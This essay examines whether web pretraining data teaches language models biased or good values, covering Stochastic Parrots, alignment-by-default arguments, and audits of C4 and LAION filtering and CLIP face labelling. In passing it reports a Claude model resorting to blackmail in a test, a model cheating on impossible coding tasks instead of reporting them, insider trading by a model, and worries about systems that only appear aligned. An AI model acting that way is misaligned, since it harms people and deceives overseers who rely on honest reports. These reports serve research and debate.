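# The AI ethics critique of pretraining data: why web text may teach biased rather than good human values

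## The critics' claim and the optimists' reading

Language and image models learn mostly by imitating text from billions of web pages, or web images and the descriptions that appeared beside them. Some AI ethics scholars, including Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Abeba Birhane, argue that this pretraining data overrepresents the views of dominant groups, some of them hateful, and that models trained to imitate it will reproduce those views. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, are more optimistic about the same data. They think that a model that can predict human writing must have gained a working knowledge of human values, and that this makes it easier to align than a machine that starts from nothing.

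### Pretraining, base models and alignment training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A language model receives a stretch of text from a very large dataset and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any text and is called a base model.

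Suppose a base model is trained on 100 sentences about a doctor, identical up to the pronoun, of which 70 continue with "he" and 30 with "she". If the model gives "he" the probability p and "she" the probability 1 − p, its average penalty in training is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 0.7, so the best predictor gives "he" a probability equal to its frequency in the data. That probability doesn't measure whether writers approve of the imbalance, or how many doctors are men, since writers may mention male doctors more often than their share of the profession would suggest.

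These probabilities affect what the model writes. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that a language model fresh from pretraining outputs what it expects to see, and that nothing in the algorithm separates expecting a word from wanting it. Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 0.7 as the pronoun for a doctor. A program that draws words at random according to their probabilities will write "he" seven times in ten, while one that always takes the most likely word will write "he" every time, which exaggerates the tendency in the data. But the 0.7 is an average over contexts. If an earlier sentence names the doctor as Maria, a good predictor drops the probability of "he" to nearly zero. So a base model has many tendencies, each tied to a kind of text, and a developer who can control the context or retrain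 the model has some choice among them.

Alignment training is the later stage in which developers exercise that choice. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, describe it as steering a model towards outputs that people, and increasingly other AI models, judge to fit certain preferences, such as helpfulness or fairness. In the most common method, developers turn human judgements of the model's answers into a reward function, a formula that scores outputs, and update the model's parameters to raise the score. Public chatbots have all gone through some form of this training, but BERT and GPT-3, the models discussed in the best-known version of the critique, had not.

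### The argument of "Stochastic Parrots"

That version comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Angelina McMillan-Major was then a doctoral student in her department. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who signed under a joke pseudonym, had led Google's AI ethics research team. In late 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked for an explanation and spoke of resigning if she didn't get one, and Google told her that it accepted her resignation. Mitchell left some weeks later, and both say that Google fired them. UW News called the reasons unsettled in *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021).

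The paper also covers energy use and wasted research effort. On data, Bender and colleagues argue that the people who write the web are not a fair sample of humanity, and that the sample narrows at every stage, from who has internet access to who feels welcome on large sites, which pages a crawler finds and what a filter removes. They argue that the remaining text leans towards the hegemonic viewpoint, their term for the outlook of a society's dominant groups, which readers come to treat as normal and neutral. They also write that, for English from the United States and Britain, white supremacist and misogynistic views are overrepresented in the training data relative to the population. They infer this from who takes part online, without comparing opinions in a dataset with opinions in a survey.

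Bender and colleagues argue that a model that predicts biased text well will reproduce the bias, and they expect it to amplify the bias in some cases, as the program that always writes "he" does. They describe a continuum that runs from mild phrases such as "woman doctor", which implies that a plain doctor is a man, through contested labels such as "illegals" for undocumented immigrants, to racial slurs. A word filter can catch slurs, but not a news report that calls a woman's complaint about sexism a tantrum. They cite evidence from both ends of the continuum. One group of researchers found that BERT linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and that texts about mental illness dwelt disproportionately on gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction. Another found that models like GPT-3 could produce abusive sentences after harmless openings.

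The harm comes about through readers, who are used to words that somebody meant and read a machine's output the same way. Bender and colleagues recall a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Automatic translation turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police, who read the fluent output as his words, arrested him. When the output contains a stereotype, readers from the stereotyped group are slighted once more, while other readers find a prejudice confirmed and may act on it. Some of this biased output also goes back onto the web, where developers collect it to train the next generation of models. A model can also do harm when it sorts or ranks people inside a larger system, because its associations can affect decisions without the operator or the person concerned ever seeing a biased sentence.

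Birhane and Vinay Prabhu, drawing on the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, had already written that it is a fantasy to feed AI on the world's beauty, ugliness and cruelty and expect to get only the beauty back. Bender and colleagues cite this remark twice.

"Stochastic parrot" is the paper's name for a language model. Stochastic means random, and a parrot repeats speech without meaning anything by it. Bender and colleagues define such a model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. They write that it has no intention to communicate and no model of the world or of the reader. Later research has weakened the claim that it has no model of the world. Researchers trained a small network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside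 it. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match.

The argument about bias does not depend on the parrot metaphor, though. A system with an excellent model of the world can still write "he" for every doctor, and people can still believe what it writes. The metaphor does clarify what the critics mean by "values". They ascribe no intentions to models, so they must mean patterns in text and what those patterns do to people once a machine repeats them at scale, rather than a model's approval or convictions.

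### How pretraining might help

Alignment optimists approach the same data with a different worry. Much early writing on AI risk imagined a powerful machine pursuing a goal that its makers had written down. The usual example was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips because nothing in its goal forbids it. Nobody knew how to write down human values completely enough to prevent this, but nobody needs to if a model can learn them from text.

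John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) states this hope carefully and modestly. Wentworth argues that accurate prediction alone is not enough. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would contain that person's values in some sense, but no one could find them in it or tell another machine to pursue them. Neural networks, however, do not work molecule by molecule. Researchers have found that networks trained only to predict often contain a simple internal marker for a concept such as "tree", sometimes a single artificial neuron. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning that it keeps the information about a clump of matter that is relevant to things far away and drops the rest, such as the position of each cell. A system with limited capacity has to summarise in this way to predict anything. He thinks "human" is the same kind of abstraction, with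 human values as one component, and puts the chance that good predictors end up with a simple, usable concept of human values at about 70%.

Wentworth then asks whether later training would lead a system that has the concept to act on it. Any data that developers collect about what people want only approximates what they really want. A learner that fits such data perfectly will also learn its errors, aiming, for instance, at answers that raters like rather than answers that are good. But a learner that already has a concept of human values can score well by simply using it. This requires data good enough to point to the concept, but noisy enough that the learner does not work out how the developers gathered the data and aim at that instead. Wentworth says that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. He gives this step a 10–20% chance, assuming that the concept is there. Multiplying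 that by his figure for the concept being there gives 7–14%, and his own estimate for the whole path is about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. The failure he most expects is a system that only looks aligned to the people checking it.

Three years later Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope were far more confident, putting the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% in their essay "AI is easy to control" (2023). They argue that developers have more control over a neural network than parents have over a child's brain. Parents can influence the brain only from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments, and still most children take on their culture's values fairly well. Developers can read every parameter of a model and compute which changes would produce the behaviour they want. But children also absorb their culture's prejudices, so the comparison supports the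 critics' concern too.

Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, objected in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) that the essay conflates two claims: that an AI will be able to work out what humans want, which he thinks is obvious, and that it will care, which he thinks is the hard part. Pope replied that Soares had missed the point, because he and Belrose were arguing that a network can easily learn human values and connect them with its decisions, so that training would produce an aligned system well before one capable of destroying civilisation. Whether the connection forms that easily is an empirical question, and a model's skill at judging moral questions does not settle it. Byrnes objected more narrowly that the essay's reasoning covers AI that learns roughly as today's language models do, while he expects the most powerful systems to learn in some other way. For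 systems like today's, he found many of both the optimistic and the pessimistic points plausible.

The version that bears most directly on the critics' claim is the Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, an April 2026 essay with almost the same title as Wentworth's. It argues that pretraining gives a model a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer and how ideas like help and harm are related. Later training, on this account, adds little and mostly selects from what is already there. The essay bases this view on the norms involved in using language. A promise binds the person who makes it, an accusation calls for a reply, and an excuse accepts a standard but claims an exception. A model cannot predict such exchanges well without some grasp of these norms.

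The optimists' best answer to the charge that the web is full of bad behaviour is that web text also records how people judge it. Where people write about cruelty, others often condemn it or make excuses for it, and all of that carries information about right and wrong. A model can therefore learn what bad behaviour is even from a dataset that is bad on average.

The Cosmos Institute essay offers only weak evidence for its idea. It cites research from March 2026 in which base models predicted people's choices in repeated strategic games better than models with alignment training did, by a ratio of nearly ten to one. This shows that base models capture how people behave, including how they retaliate, but it is weak evidence that they learn good values. The essay also cites work by the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers found internal patterns resembling emotions in a Claude model and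 traced them largely to pretraining. When they strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model resorted to blackmail more often in a test. The essay interprets such behaviour as the human habit of cutting corners under pressure. It concedes that models inherit "all of us", not just the best of us, which is consistent with the critique by Benjamin, Birhane and Prabhu.

Confidence has nonetheless grown among people who work on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) that models learn what is good and bad during pretraining, and that later training quickly pushes them towards the good. He then quit his job in AI safety. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reported that David Dalrymple of the British research agency ARIA had cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Readers of Garriga-Alonso's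 post were less sure. One complained that models invented quotations for him daily, and another cited Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible coding tasks even when told to report the problem instead.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides agree that pretraining strongly shapes a model, for bad as well as good. They differ over whether to judge a dataset by its average or by what developers can select from it. The critics look at how a model behaves without steering, and at the biases that remain after steering. The optimists reply that later training can find a good standard as long as the model contains one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers experimental evidence that the mix of data matters and that developers can change it. Adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data of a mid-sized model cut its misalignment score from 45% to 9%.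 However, those documents described AI systems, not women or disabled people. The optimists also rarely discuss the fact that selection cannot recover what the dataset lacks. If Bender and colleagues are right that collection and filtering reduce the share of text marginalised people write about themselves, the missing text includes some of the best evidence of what harms them. The Cosmos Institute essay acknowledges only briefly that the normative prior depends on the makeup of the data.

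The two camps also fear different things. Wentworth worries about deception, and Belrose and Pope estimate the probability of extinction, while Bender and colleagues write about stereotyping, abuse and lost opportunities. A model could obey its developers perfectly, never seek power, and still mark down job applicants for their dialect. The optimists would consider that model a flawed success, whereas the critics would see the failure they had predicted. Smart and colleagues, who include Birhane, add the political charge that talk of AI as a danger to human survival helps the companies that build it escape accountability for what it does now. Not every optimist fits this description. In *The conscience of AI* (2024), a profile by Oregon State University, Pope said that he worried less about a malicious machine than about who would control and benefit from AI, and about a "values lock-in"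 that brings social progress to a halt. Bender and colleagues had warned of a similar risk, which they called value lock, in which a model trained on old text keeps old norms in use after society has moved on.

Another question is who decides which values are good. Smart and colleagues read 94 much-cited papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use "preferences" instead, which can reduce a complicated moral view to a choice between two answers. They scored the papers themselves, and the sample stops in 2024, but the same gap appears in the optimists' writing. Garriga-Alonso defended a model that had traded on inside information by saying that it was following its users' wishes, and added in a footnote that he did not think insider trading immoral; he later called the footnote naive. Wentworth's comparison with trees is weaker here, because people seldom disagree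 over whether something is a tree. Bender and colleagues give online sexual harassment as a contrary case, since men and women differ significantly in what they count as harassment, and the #MeToo movement has changed what both groups count. A model that has read enough of the argument may represent every position in it, but its developers still have to choose which one it will apply.

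## How web text comes to favour dominant views

The losses that Bender and colleagues describe, from internet access to filtering, can add up to a large slant even if each is modest. Suppose two groups write equal amounts, and each of four steps keeps 95% of one group's text but 80% of the other's. The second group's text then makes up only a third of the dataset. These percentages are invented, and nobody has real ones for most of the steps, though researchers have since measured the filtering step in some detail.

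### Who writes, who stays and what crawlers find

Younger people and people in richer countries are more likely to have internet access, and developers then draw more heavily on some parts of the web than others. OpenAI assembled GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 Pew Research Center survey found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. On Wikipedia, another standard source of training data, surveys have found that 8.8–15% of editors are women or girls.

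The Reddit figures, though, describe the people who chose the links, most of whom did not write the pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined a public replica of GPT-2's dataset and found that 1% of its web domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC, the Guardian and the large American newspapers ranked highest. Journalists are also an unrepresentative group, since racial minorities made up 37% of the US population in 2018 but 17% of newsroom staff. This fits the claim that dominant groups write most of the data, but it suggests that many of the writers are journalists rather than young men posting on forums.

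The evidence on who stays on a site consists of case studies. Bender and colleagues cite an ethnographic study of Twitter that documented several cases in which the site suspended people who had received death threats and left the senders' accounts open. The people harassed included trans people, disabled people, sex workers and victims of domestic abuse. When such people leave, the site comes to suit the remaining users better, and more of the people it doesn't suit leave too. The cases show that this happens but don't measure how much text is lost as a result.

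Crawlers find pages by following links, so they tend to miss pages that few others link to. Bender and colleagues give the example of a community of older bloggers in the United States and Britain who write about age discrimination, a subject that some of them would rather not discuss on social media. It is reasonable to infer from how crawlers work that they miss some of these blogs, but the researchers did not count how many.

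### What filters remove

Much of the raw web is boilerplate, computer code, spam and pornography, so every developer filters it. Bender and colleagues complained in 2021 that nobody knew what else the filters removed. They were especially worried about C4, a dataset drawn from the public web archive Common Crawl. Its developers discarded every page that contained any of about 400 banned words. Most of the words concern sex, and a few are racial slurs or white supremacist terms. The list also includes words such as "twink", which gay men use for each other, so the filter removes pages that LGBTQ people write for one another.

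In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without its word blocklist. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, and about a fifth of the text. When the researchers grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Terms for sexual orientation made removal more likely than any other identity terms did. The researchers also read a small sample of the removed pages, and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these sampled pages were therefore offensive or sexual, but the list also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about subjects like same-sex marriage.

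They found that the list removed 42% of the pages that a classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned, against 6.2% of White-aligned pages. But the classifier was trained on tweets and does badly on web pages. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues had native speakers check about a thousand C4 pages that the same classifier had labelled African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half, and in only 23% of the pages with the classifier's highest confidence scores. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. So the 42% figure must partly reflect the removal of spam and music pages.

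The same check implies that real dialect is even rarer in training data than the classifier's counts suggest. Across 12 public datasets, the classifier labelled between 0.0009% and 0.18% of documents as dialect, with the lowest share in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only "educational" pages. The right share is unknown, because not every Black American writes in the dialect, especially on formal web pages, but it is hard to believe that it is this low.

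Other filters score a page by how closely it resembles text that developers consider good. GPT-3's filter was a simple classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit from random pages in Common Crawl. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas scored higher, as the critics would expect, but the individual effects were modest. The average score was one percentage point higher for each doubling of local house prices, or for each 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree. All the measured factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools, and public schools scored slightly above private ones. Subject matter had a much larger effect, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points above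 those about food. The filter also gave reliable and unreliable news sites the same scores, so it favours text that looks like news.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored somewhat lower. One program for detecting English was 2.4 times as likely to discard a page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe. Such programs have trouble with foreign names and with pages that give the same text in two languages. Unexpectedly, nearly all the filters favoured individuals' pages over those of organisations, and a country's wealth had no significant effect on its pages' scores.

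Developers use a different filter for datasets of captioned images. A model called CLIP scores how well each image matches its caption, and developers discard the pairs with low scores. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied CLIP to 12.8 million pairs and kept the top 30%, following the usual practice. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms. In a sample of images showing one face, software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. The results for race did not follow this pattern, as images that the researchers' method grouped as Black passed most often, those grouped as White next to last, and those grouped as Asian least often.

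Makers of newer text datasets rely less on banned words in the text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million web domains, combined with a check for suspicious words in a page's address. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb also blocks adult sites by address. FineWeb-Edu adds a classifier trained on another AI model's ratings of educational value. Blocking by address should avoid removing a medical page just because it mentions sex. The educational classifier may exclude more informal writing, since FineWeb-Edu is the dataset with the least African American English.

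Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters, including C4's word list, on pages from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the word list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. It flagged 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. These figures leave out every sentence that no filter flagged, so they are not removal rates for the web as a whole. Two students who read 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of the flagged ones, but the researchers had deliberately filled that sample with cases on which the filters disagreed.

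The quality filters compared in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) left most of the harmful text in place and affected mentions of men more than mentions of women. The evidence for the critics is good on sexual orientation, fairly good on dialect and weak on social class. On gender, it depends on the filter.

### Value lock

Even a perfectly balanced dataset would age, and a model trained on it would keep the old norms. Bender and colleagues call this value lock and give Black Lives Matter as an example. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings of Black people faster and more fully, and revised articles about earlier cases. A model trained before those revisions would have learned the older framing. A movement that the press ignores may be missing from the data, and reporters tend to cover violent clashes more than peaceful protest.

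Bender and colleagues doubt that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. Web data is fairly fresh, however. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 92% of C4's pages dated from the decade before its collection in 2019, and Common Crawl keeps publishing new snapshots that developers can use to train new models. Values are therefore less firmly fixed than the term "value-lock" suggests. But old pages stay online, and a model that learns from frequencies will pick up a new norm only as people write enough to outweigh the old text, unless the context indicates which period to imitate. Bender and colleagues allow that fine-tuning, a shorter round of later training, might help, but somebody would still have to choose the text for it.

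### Are extreme views overrepresented?

The paper's boldest claim is that white supremacist and misogynistic views are overrepresented in English training data. This could easily be true, because a view's share of the text depends on how much its holders write as well as how many of them there are. If 2% of people held such a view and each wrote ten times as much as each other person, they would produce about 17% of the text.

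To test whether web text overrepresents misogyny, for example, researchers would have to apply the same definition of it to a sample of a dataset and to a representative survey. Nobody appears to have done this. Audits count the hate speech in a dataset, but without a matching survey they cannot show whether it is overrepresented. Bender and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-2's training data included 63,000 documents from banned Reddit forums and 272,000 from unreliable news sites. The public replica of that dataset holds about 8 million documents. The finding shows that the data included objectionable sources, but not whether their views are more common there than among the public.

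*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) comes closest to testing the claim about extreme views. Across several public datasets, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about three to one on average. Political leaning is a poor measure of racism or misogyny, which also occur on the left, and a mostly liberal dataset can contain a small amount of vicious text. Still, the result is a problem for an argument based on who uses Reddit. Gururangan and colleagues note that 43% of Reddit's users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative, so a surplus of young men does not by itself imply a surplus of far-right opinion. The claim about extreme views remains a guess, but the more modest claim that dominant groups write and select most of the data does not depend on it.

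### Goldberg's criticism

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language, raised two objections in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), though he endorsed most of the paper. First, he thought it was wrong to focus on model size, because a small model can be just as racist and just as hard to interpret. The title's question about whether language models can be too big might lead people to conclude that small models are safe. Gebru replied that "size" included the size of the training data. Goldberg answered that the paper shows only that a large dataset is not automatically diverse, not that large datasets are bad.

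He was largely right about this. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that small models trained on small datasets pick up biases much as standard models do. One of Goldberg's readers added that a small dataset may leave out small groups. A sample of 1,000 German borrowers, for example, will almost certainly miss the problems of the country's 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority. The argument about size still holds in one respect, which is that people can check a smaller share of the text as developers collect more of it.

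Goldberg's second objection was that the paper takes one side in a political dispute without admitting that there is a dispute. Developers can want a model to reflect its data as it is, or to reflect the world as they think it should be, and he thought the paper's idea of how the world should be was North American and left-leaning. There are reasons to want a model that reflects its data as it is. A model that has never seen a slur cannot recognise abuse, historians may want a model that keeps every prejudice of the texts they study, and novelists may want characters who swear. Goldberg would rather deal with harmful output in each application than in the language model itself.

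Part of Goldberg's criticism misreads the paper. Bender and colleagues object to the word list used to filter C4 partly because it removes text in which people reclaim slurs, so they aren't asking for data without slurs. They also say outright that building a definition of something like sexual harassment into a product is "necessarily political". Goldberg later acknowledged that the section he disliked could be read as a list of risks for users to weigh, in which case much of his complaint no longer applies.

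Another reader accused Goldberg of treating the scraped web as if it were the world. He replied that he had claimed only that text from Reddit reflects how people write on Reddit, and that a model of that can be useful. This is true of a historian's model, but it is much less help to the maker of a general chatbot, who has to decide which text to collect before the model can reflect it. Gururangan and colleagues write that no corpus is truly general-purpose. Goldberg also conceded that current models do not reflect their data accurately, since they probably exaggerate what is common and neglect what is rare. But his question of who gets to decide what a model should avoid is fair, and careful curation gives that decision to the curators without answering the question.

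### Documentation debt

The paper recommends choosing what goes into a dataset rather than collecting everything and filtering it afterwards. Developers should seek out communities that the web underrepresents, budget for documentation from the start, and collect only as much data as that budget can cover. Otherwise they will incur what Bender and colleagues call documentation debt, where a dataset is undocumented and has become too large to document afterwards.

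Taken literally, the rule would end pretraining at its present scale. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes a training mix of two public web datasets with 5.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 30 times the size of C4. One person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need over 100,000 years to read it.

Some developers follow the rule on a smaller scale. The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a dataset built mainly for Dutch, uses licensed and mostly curated sources and leaves out Reddit and Common Crawl to try to reduce bias. But curated text has its own slant. The BabyLM researchers found that men were mentioned more than women even in a dataset of Wikipedia articles and books similar to BERT's training data.

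Large web datasets can be described after they are collected, at least roughly, so "too large to describe afterwards" was too pessimistic. Dodge and colleagues documented C4 two years after its collection. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic tools to label the apparent gender and race of more than 276 million people in a dataset of 400 million captioned images. Such tools make mistakes, as the dialect classifier did. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found persistent gaps in language models' ability to detect bias, notably in text that targets several groups at once. An automatic audit can show a developer where to look, but people still have to read samples.

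All of these audits cover public datasets. Deas and colleagues could not examine the data behind GPT-4o or Llama 3 because the companies have not released it, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the origins of pretraining data "complex, layered, and opaque". Despite the size of their datasets, the companies could run the same audits themselves and publish the results without releasing the text.

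## What audits of the LAION datasets found

The critics' most detailed audits of training data concern captioned images. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, built its datasets from Common Crawl by collecting links to images together with their alt-text, the description that a web page attaches to an image. Alt-text lets screen readers describe pictures to blind people, but many sites leave it out or fill it with search terms. LAION wanted to give researchers an open substitute for the private data that OpenAI had used to train CLIP, its model for matching images with text, and because the datasets were public, outsiders could also inspect them.

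### Pornography in LAION-400M

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) report in *Multimodal datasets* that the ordinary words "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) all brought up images from pornographic sites when typed into the dataset's search page. Some of the images they found showed rape.

The search page used CLIP to find the images closest to a query, so the results might have reflected CLIP's associations as much as the dataset's contents. To check, the researchers searched the captions directly. They found 34,516 entries whose captions contained "Desi", a word for South Asian people and culture, and 34.1% of these also had one of seven sexual terms in the caption or the image's web address. The share was 28.2% for "Latina" and about 16% for "nun".

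This was a crude test. The seven terms include "hot" and "adult", so an adult-sized nun costume would count as pornography. The paper leaves unclear whether parts of words counted too. If they did, "hot" would also match "photo", which is common in image addresses, and "sex" would match "Essex". The search for "Desi" must have required a whole word, since "design" surely occurs in far more than 34,516 of 414 million captions. But web addresses run words together, so a whole-word search would miss most sexual terms there. The researchers also gave no figure for a neutral word such as "man", which would have shown how many false matches to expect. LAION's own tags marked 79% of the "Desi" matches as unlikely to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign of unreliable tags, but it could also mean that the word list caught many harmless pictures.

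The search results still leave no doubt that the dataset linked pornography to everyday words for women. LAION's estimate that less than 1% of the images were unsafe could also be true. A model learns which images go with each word, so what it associates with "Latina" depends on the images captioned with that word, and a pornographic site is probably much more likely than a family album to label a woman by her ethnicity. LAION's CLIP filter could not prevent this, since a pornographic caption may match its image perfectly.

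### The Hate Content Rate

LAION's next English dataset, LAION-2B-en, was more than five times as large. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, asked whether it was also more hateful. They drew 3.2 million captions at random from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, and ran them through pysentimiento, a free program that scores text from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive language. Their measure, the Hate Content Rate, is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold:

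Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions scoring above the threshold) ÷ (captions sampled)

At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M (95% confidence interval 0.292% to 0.304%) and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en (0.341% to 0.347%). The intervals don't overlap, and the larger dataset had the higher rate at every threshold, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers report a rise of about 12%, a cautious figure based on the nearest ends of the two intervals, 0.304% and 0.341%. The central estimates differ by about 15%.

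The program flagged 3.0 captions per thousand in the smaller dataset and 3.4 in the larger one, or one extra caption in every 2,200. Across the full datasets, that means roughly 1.2 million flagged captions in the smaller and 8 million in the larger, but most of that increase comes from the dataset's growth. For a model that learns from frequencies, the share of hateful captions in its training data would be only slightly higher.

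The datasets differed in filtering as well as size, because LAION lowered the minimum CLIP score from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger one. The researchers mention this as a possible cause of the difference in results, and also suggest that LAION may have drawn more on low-quality parts of Common Crawl. The comparison shows that this larger dataset was slightly worse than its predecessor, but two datasets with different filters cannot establish the scaling law that the paper's title implies.

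The result also depends on a single classifier, pysentimiento. In the paper's examples, it gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a headline attacking Joe Biden's spending on illegal immigrants, and an aggression score of 0.52 to a joke about burning a man's trousers. Other examples are violent pornography. The paper gives the same two rates for captions that pass the threshold on hatefulness alone and for captions that pass it on any of the three scores, so it is unclear whether jokes like this one count toward them. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) write in *Into the LAION's Den*, a later version of the audit, that they know of no research on how well pysentimiento handles different varieties of English, and they ask others to repeat the work with different classifiers.

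The later version also tests LAION's safety filter, which rates images without using their captions. In LAION-2B-en, about 6% of the images rated unsafe had captions that scored above 0.5 for hatefulness, compared with 0.24% of the images rated safe. Discarding every image rated unsafe would therefore cut the rate of such captions from 3.4 to 2.4 per thousand, leaving about two-thirds of them in the dataset. Some of the remaining captions described sexual violence against women but accompanied inoffensive images. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering images and text together, but warn that filters can erase marginalised people's language, as C4's word list did.

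LAION withdrew its datasets in December 2023 after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the collection that includes LAION-2B-en. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups and other partners. The clean-up targeted illegal images rather than hateful captions.

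### The face-labelling test

In their first 2023 paper, Birhane and colleagues tested whether a difference of less than one caption in a thousand could affect a model. They compared CLIP models of the same large design, ViT-L-14, trained on different datasets. They used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects chose their own race and gender from a short list and posed in identical grey T-shirts with neutral expressions. For each portrait, the model scored eight captions beginning "A photo of". One ended with "human being", and the others ended with seven offensive labels that OpenAI had used in its test of CLIP: animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person. The highest-scoring caption became the portrait's label.

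| Share of faces given the label | OpenAI's private data | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human being", all faces | 13.4% | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| "Criminal", Black men | 20.4% | 14.0% | 77.4% |
| "Criminal", Black women | 22.1% | 21.2% | 41.3% |

Meanwhile, the model trained on LAION-2B-en was 1.5 percentage points more accurate on a standard object recognition test than the one trained on LAION-400M, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen an improvement.

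The model had to choose one of eight options, seven of which were insults, so the percentages do not estimate how often such a model would call someone a criminal in ordinary use. People also seldom caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", which was the neutral option. They write a name, a job or "woman smiling", so the low scores for "human being" may partly reflect how people write captions.

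Counting only the top label also exaggerates small changes. CLIP multiplies its similarity scores by 100 before turning them into probabilities, so a lead of 0.01 makes one label about 2.7 times as probable as another. If "criminal" moves from a close second to a narrow first for most faces, the count rises sharply. The average probability of "criminal" for Black men roughly tripled, from 0.22 to 0.65, while the share with "criminal" as the top label rose more than fivefold.

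A forced choice can still reveal differences between groups, since every face gets the same options. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) report in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* that the large design labelled 77% of Black faces, 71% of Latino faces, 61% of White faces and 28% of Asian faces as criminals. The 77% matches the earlier figure for Black men, which suggests that these are the rates for men after training on LAION-2B-en. If so, that model also labelled most White men as criminals, and the gap between Black and White men was 16 points.

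The 2024 paper extends the test to 14 models, but these are saved versions of only five designs. Three designs, one large and two small, had versions trained on each dataset. Moving to the larger dataset raised the "criminal" figure in the large design by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men, apparently in percentage points, but lowered it in the small designs by 20% and 47% respectively.

The design of the model mattered about as much as the data. After training on LAION-400M, the large model labelled 14% of Black men as criminals. One small model labelled 66% of Black faces that way, and the other labelled nearly every Black man that way. The researchers tested only the large model in 2023, so they started from an unusually low figure, which made the rise look more typical than it was.

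They had conceded in 2023 that choosing other labels or a smaller model could easily flip the results. They defended their choices by saying that they had copied OpenAI's labels and the published example code, and had still found a large effect. This is a fair answer to a charge of cherry-picking, but it doesn't justify a general claim about scale. The Mozilla Foundation (2024), where Birhane was a senior adviser, nonetheless announced that the larger the training dataset, the more likely a model is to classify people of colour as criminals. This was true of only one of the three model designs. A more robust finding is that every model tested labelled Black and Latino faces as criminals more often than White and Asian faces, whichever dataset it was trained on.

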